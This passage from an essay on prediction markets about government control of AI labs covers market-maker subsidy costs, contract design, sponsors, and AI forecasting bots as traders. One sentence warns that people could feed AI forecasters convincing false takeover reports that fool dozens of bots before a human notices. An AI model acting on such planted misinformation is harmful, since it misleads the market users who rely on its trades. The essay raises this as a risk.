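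That is over six times the $32 that a trader could expect from correcting Kalshi's control contract in the earlier example, and it might pay for a few hours of research. But if she waits three years and the exchange pays no interest, she gives up about $198 that a savings account would have earned on her $1,823. Nearly all of the sponsor's subsidy would then compensate her for the wait rather than pay for her research.

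If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or $6,931, however many people trade. Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the total cost depends only on the first and last prices. He also shows that a sponsor expects to lose least if she starts the price at her own estimate.

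A sponsor who thinks direction by officials has a 10% chance should therefore open the market at 10%. If traders eventually become certain of the answer, her expected loss is $3,251, compared with $6,931 if she opens at 50%. Her maximum loss is higher, though, because she would lose $23,026 if the event happened. McCluskey instead opened his 2008 contracts near 50.

Seven separate markets that start at 50% could cost $48,520 for each company. One market on every combination of outcomes would cost at most b ln 64, or $41,589, if the combinations start equally likely. There are 64 combinations (4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2) because the three stake contracts define four possible levels of ownership and the other four contracts are each Yes or No. The combined market also keeps prices consistent, so a contract on a majority stake can never cost more than a contract on a small one.

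Hanson proved that with the logarithmic rule, pricing every combination of events costs no more than pricing the basic events separately. The combined market would therefore give conditional prices at no extra cost, such as the chance that officials direct OpenAI if the government owns a quarter of it. He warns that the computation can become very heavy as the number of events grows, but 64 combinations are easy to handle. Equal starting odds would be a poor choice because they would put the chance of majority ownership at 25%. More realistic odds would again lower the expected cost and raise the worst-case cost.

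For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI together, the sponsor would pay at most about $166,000 starting from equal odds, plus the panel's fees. Moallemi and colleagues show that a sponsor can also plan when to spend the money by changing the depth of the market over time. This would help because a sponsor who offered all her money at the start might have little left to reward people for news in 2029.

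### Short deadlines and willing sponsors

Renewable one-year contracts would return traders' money sooner, and they suit the more likely events in the set. A 20% chance of a blocking power within three years is about 7% a year at a constant rate, which a market can price reasonably well. A 6% chance of direction by officials over the same period is only about 2% a year, or 0.5% a quarter. On an exchange that quotes whole cents, the lowest price for a quarterly contract would be one cent, twice the true probability.

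Short contracts also give forecasters a track record, but that record can mislead. *Hurdles of using forecasting* notes that if a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, people who predict roughly zero will usually look more accurate than people who predict 2% until it happens, which takes 50 years on average. Similarly, traders who never believed in a takeover would make steady small profits until one happened. A better set would have one contract running to 2030 for each event, with yearly contracts added only for orders and blocking powers.

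A contract could also pay out in January 2028 at whatever price the 2030 contract then has. This would free the trader's money two years early, but anyone holding the contract would gain from moving the 2030 price in their favor on the settlement date, which might be cheap in a thin market.

Finding a sponsor may be harder than designing the contracts. An investor who paid $166,000 for better forecasts would be sharing them with every rival. An AI company has more reason to want the forecasts, and its subsidy would not push prices in its favour, because the money goes to whoever turns out to be right. The company could still gain from choosing the wording or the panel, so someone else should choose both. A charitable foundation is the most natural sponsor, since it would want the prices to be public.

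### AI forecasters as traders

A person needs hours to work out whether a contract is mispriced. An AI forecaster can read the rules, check the news every morning and compare all 28 prices at a small fraction of the cost. Whether it would improve the prices depends on its accuracy.

The evidence on AI forecasting has changed quickly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests from 2024 in which the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.122. A Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, scored 0.096, and the combined forecasts of members of the public scored 0.121. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* had reported a system that matched expert humans on ForecastBench, the main academic test.

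Metaculus runs regular contests between its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each round, where zero is a tie.

| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
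| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. De Neufville had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with a company that enters the contest.

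Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One scored above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often need judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable each month. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the Institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Their results also indicate that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on short-term questions.

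A good forecaster can still lose money by betting too much or trading at bad moments. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which six AI models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. These losses do not show that the models' forecasts were poor. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites founders of AI forecasting companies who report large profits on both exchanges, though founders who lost money have less reason to talk about it.

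Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 settled forecasts to detect a small but useful advantage over market prices, an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score. The whole set of contracts for four companies would supply 28 outcomes, many of them correlated, so nobody could tell from these contracts alone whether AI traders had improved them. AI traders' record elsewhere is mostly on events a few months away, such as a company's quarterly deliveries, which are a different kind of question from a takeover in 2029.

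AI traders would be most dependable at keeping prices consistent. They would notice at once if a contract on majority ownership cost more than one on a large stake, or if two contracts with the same meaning had different prices. They would be less useful as a source of independent opinions, since many run on the same few models. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the best ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading models, so a forecast of government control over one of them may come from that company's own model. Lee and colleagues add that people could attack AI forecasters deliberately. A convincing false report of a takeover might fool dozens of bots before a human trader read it.

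### Whether anyone would use the prices

Better contracts are useful only if people consult them, and the record is discouraging. Asterisk reports that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. Metaculus's conditional questions have not caught on either. In 2021 Kalshi listed weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. They averaged only $8,000 in trading, and no hospital system or public health body seems to have adopted them.

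*Hurdles of using forecasting* attributes the problem to the questions. US intelligence agencies originally sponsored forecasting research to improve reports that officials would act on, whereas questions about AI are mostly meant to give a general understanding of the field. Before spending anything, a sponsor could ask possible users which price would change which decision. An AI company might say it would delay a costly product if the chance of a blocking power rose above 30%, and a foundation might say it would pay for model legislation if the chance of direction by officials rose above 10%. If nobody can name such a price for a contract, the sponsor can leave that contract out.

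Even a user with a figure in mind would want to know why the price was 6% and what might change it, and a market price comes with no explanation. Writing in Asterisk, the creator of Google's internal market bets that most people would prefer a chatbot's answer to Polymarket's price even if it were less accurate, because the chatbot can explain itself and answer further questions. The writer now runs FutureSearch and so has a stake in that conclusion. Still, chatbots may be an easier way to reach officials than persuading them to visit an exchange. A legislator who asks a chatbot whether the government will take over OpenAI could get the seven prices with an explanation of each, if the markets are active enough to be worth quoting.
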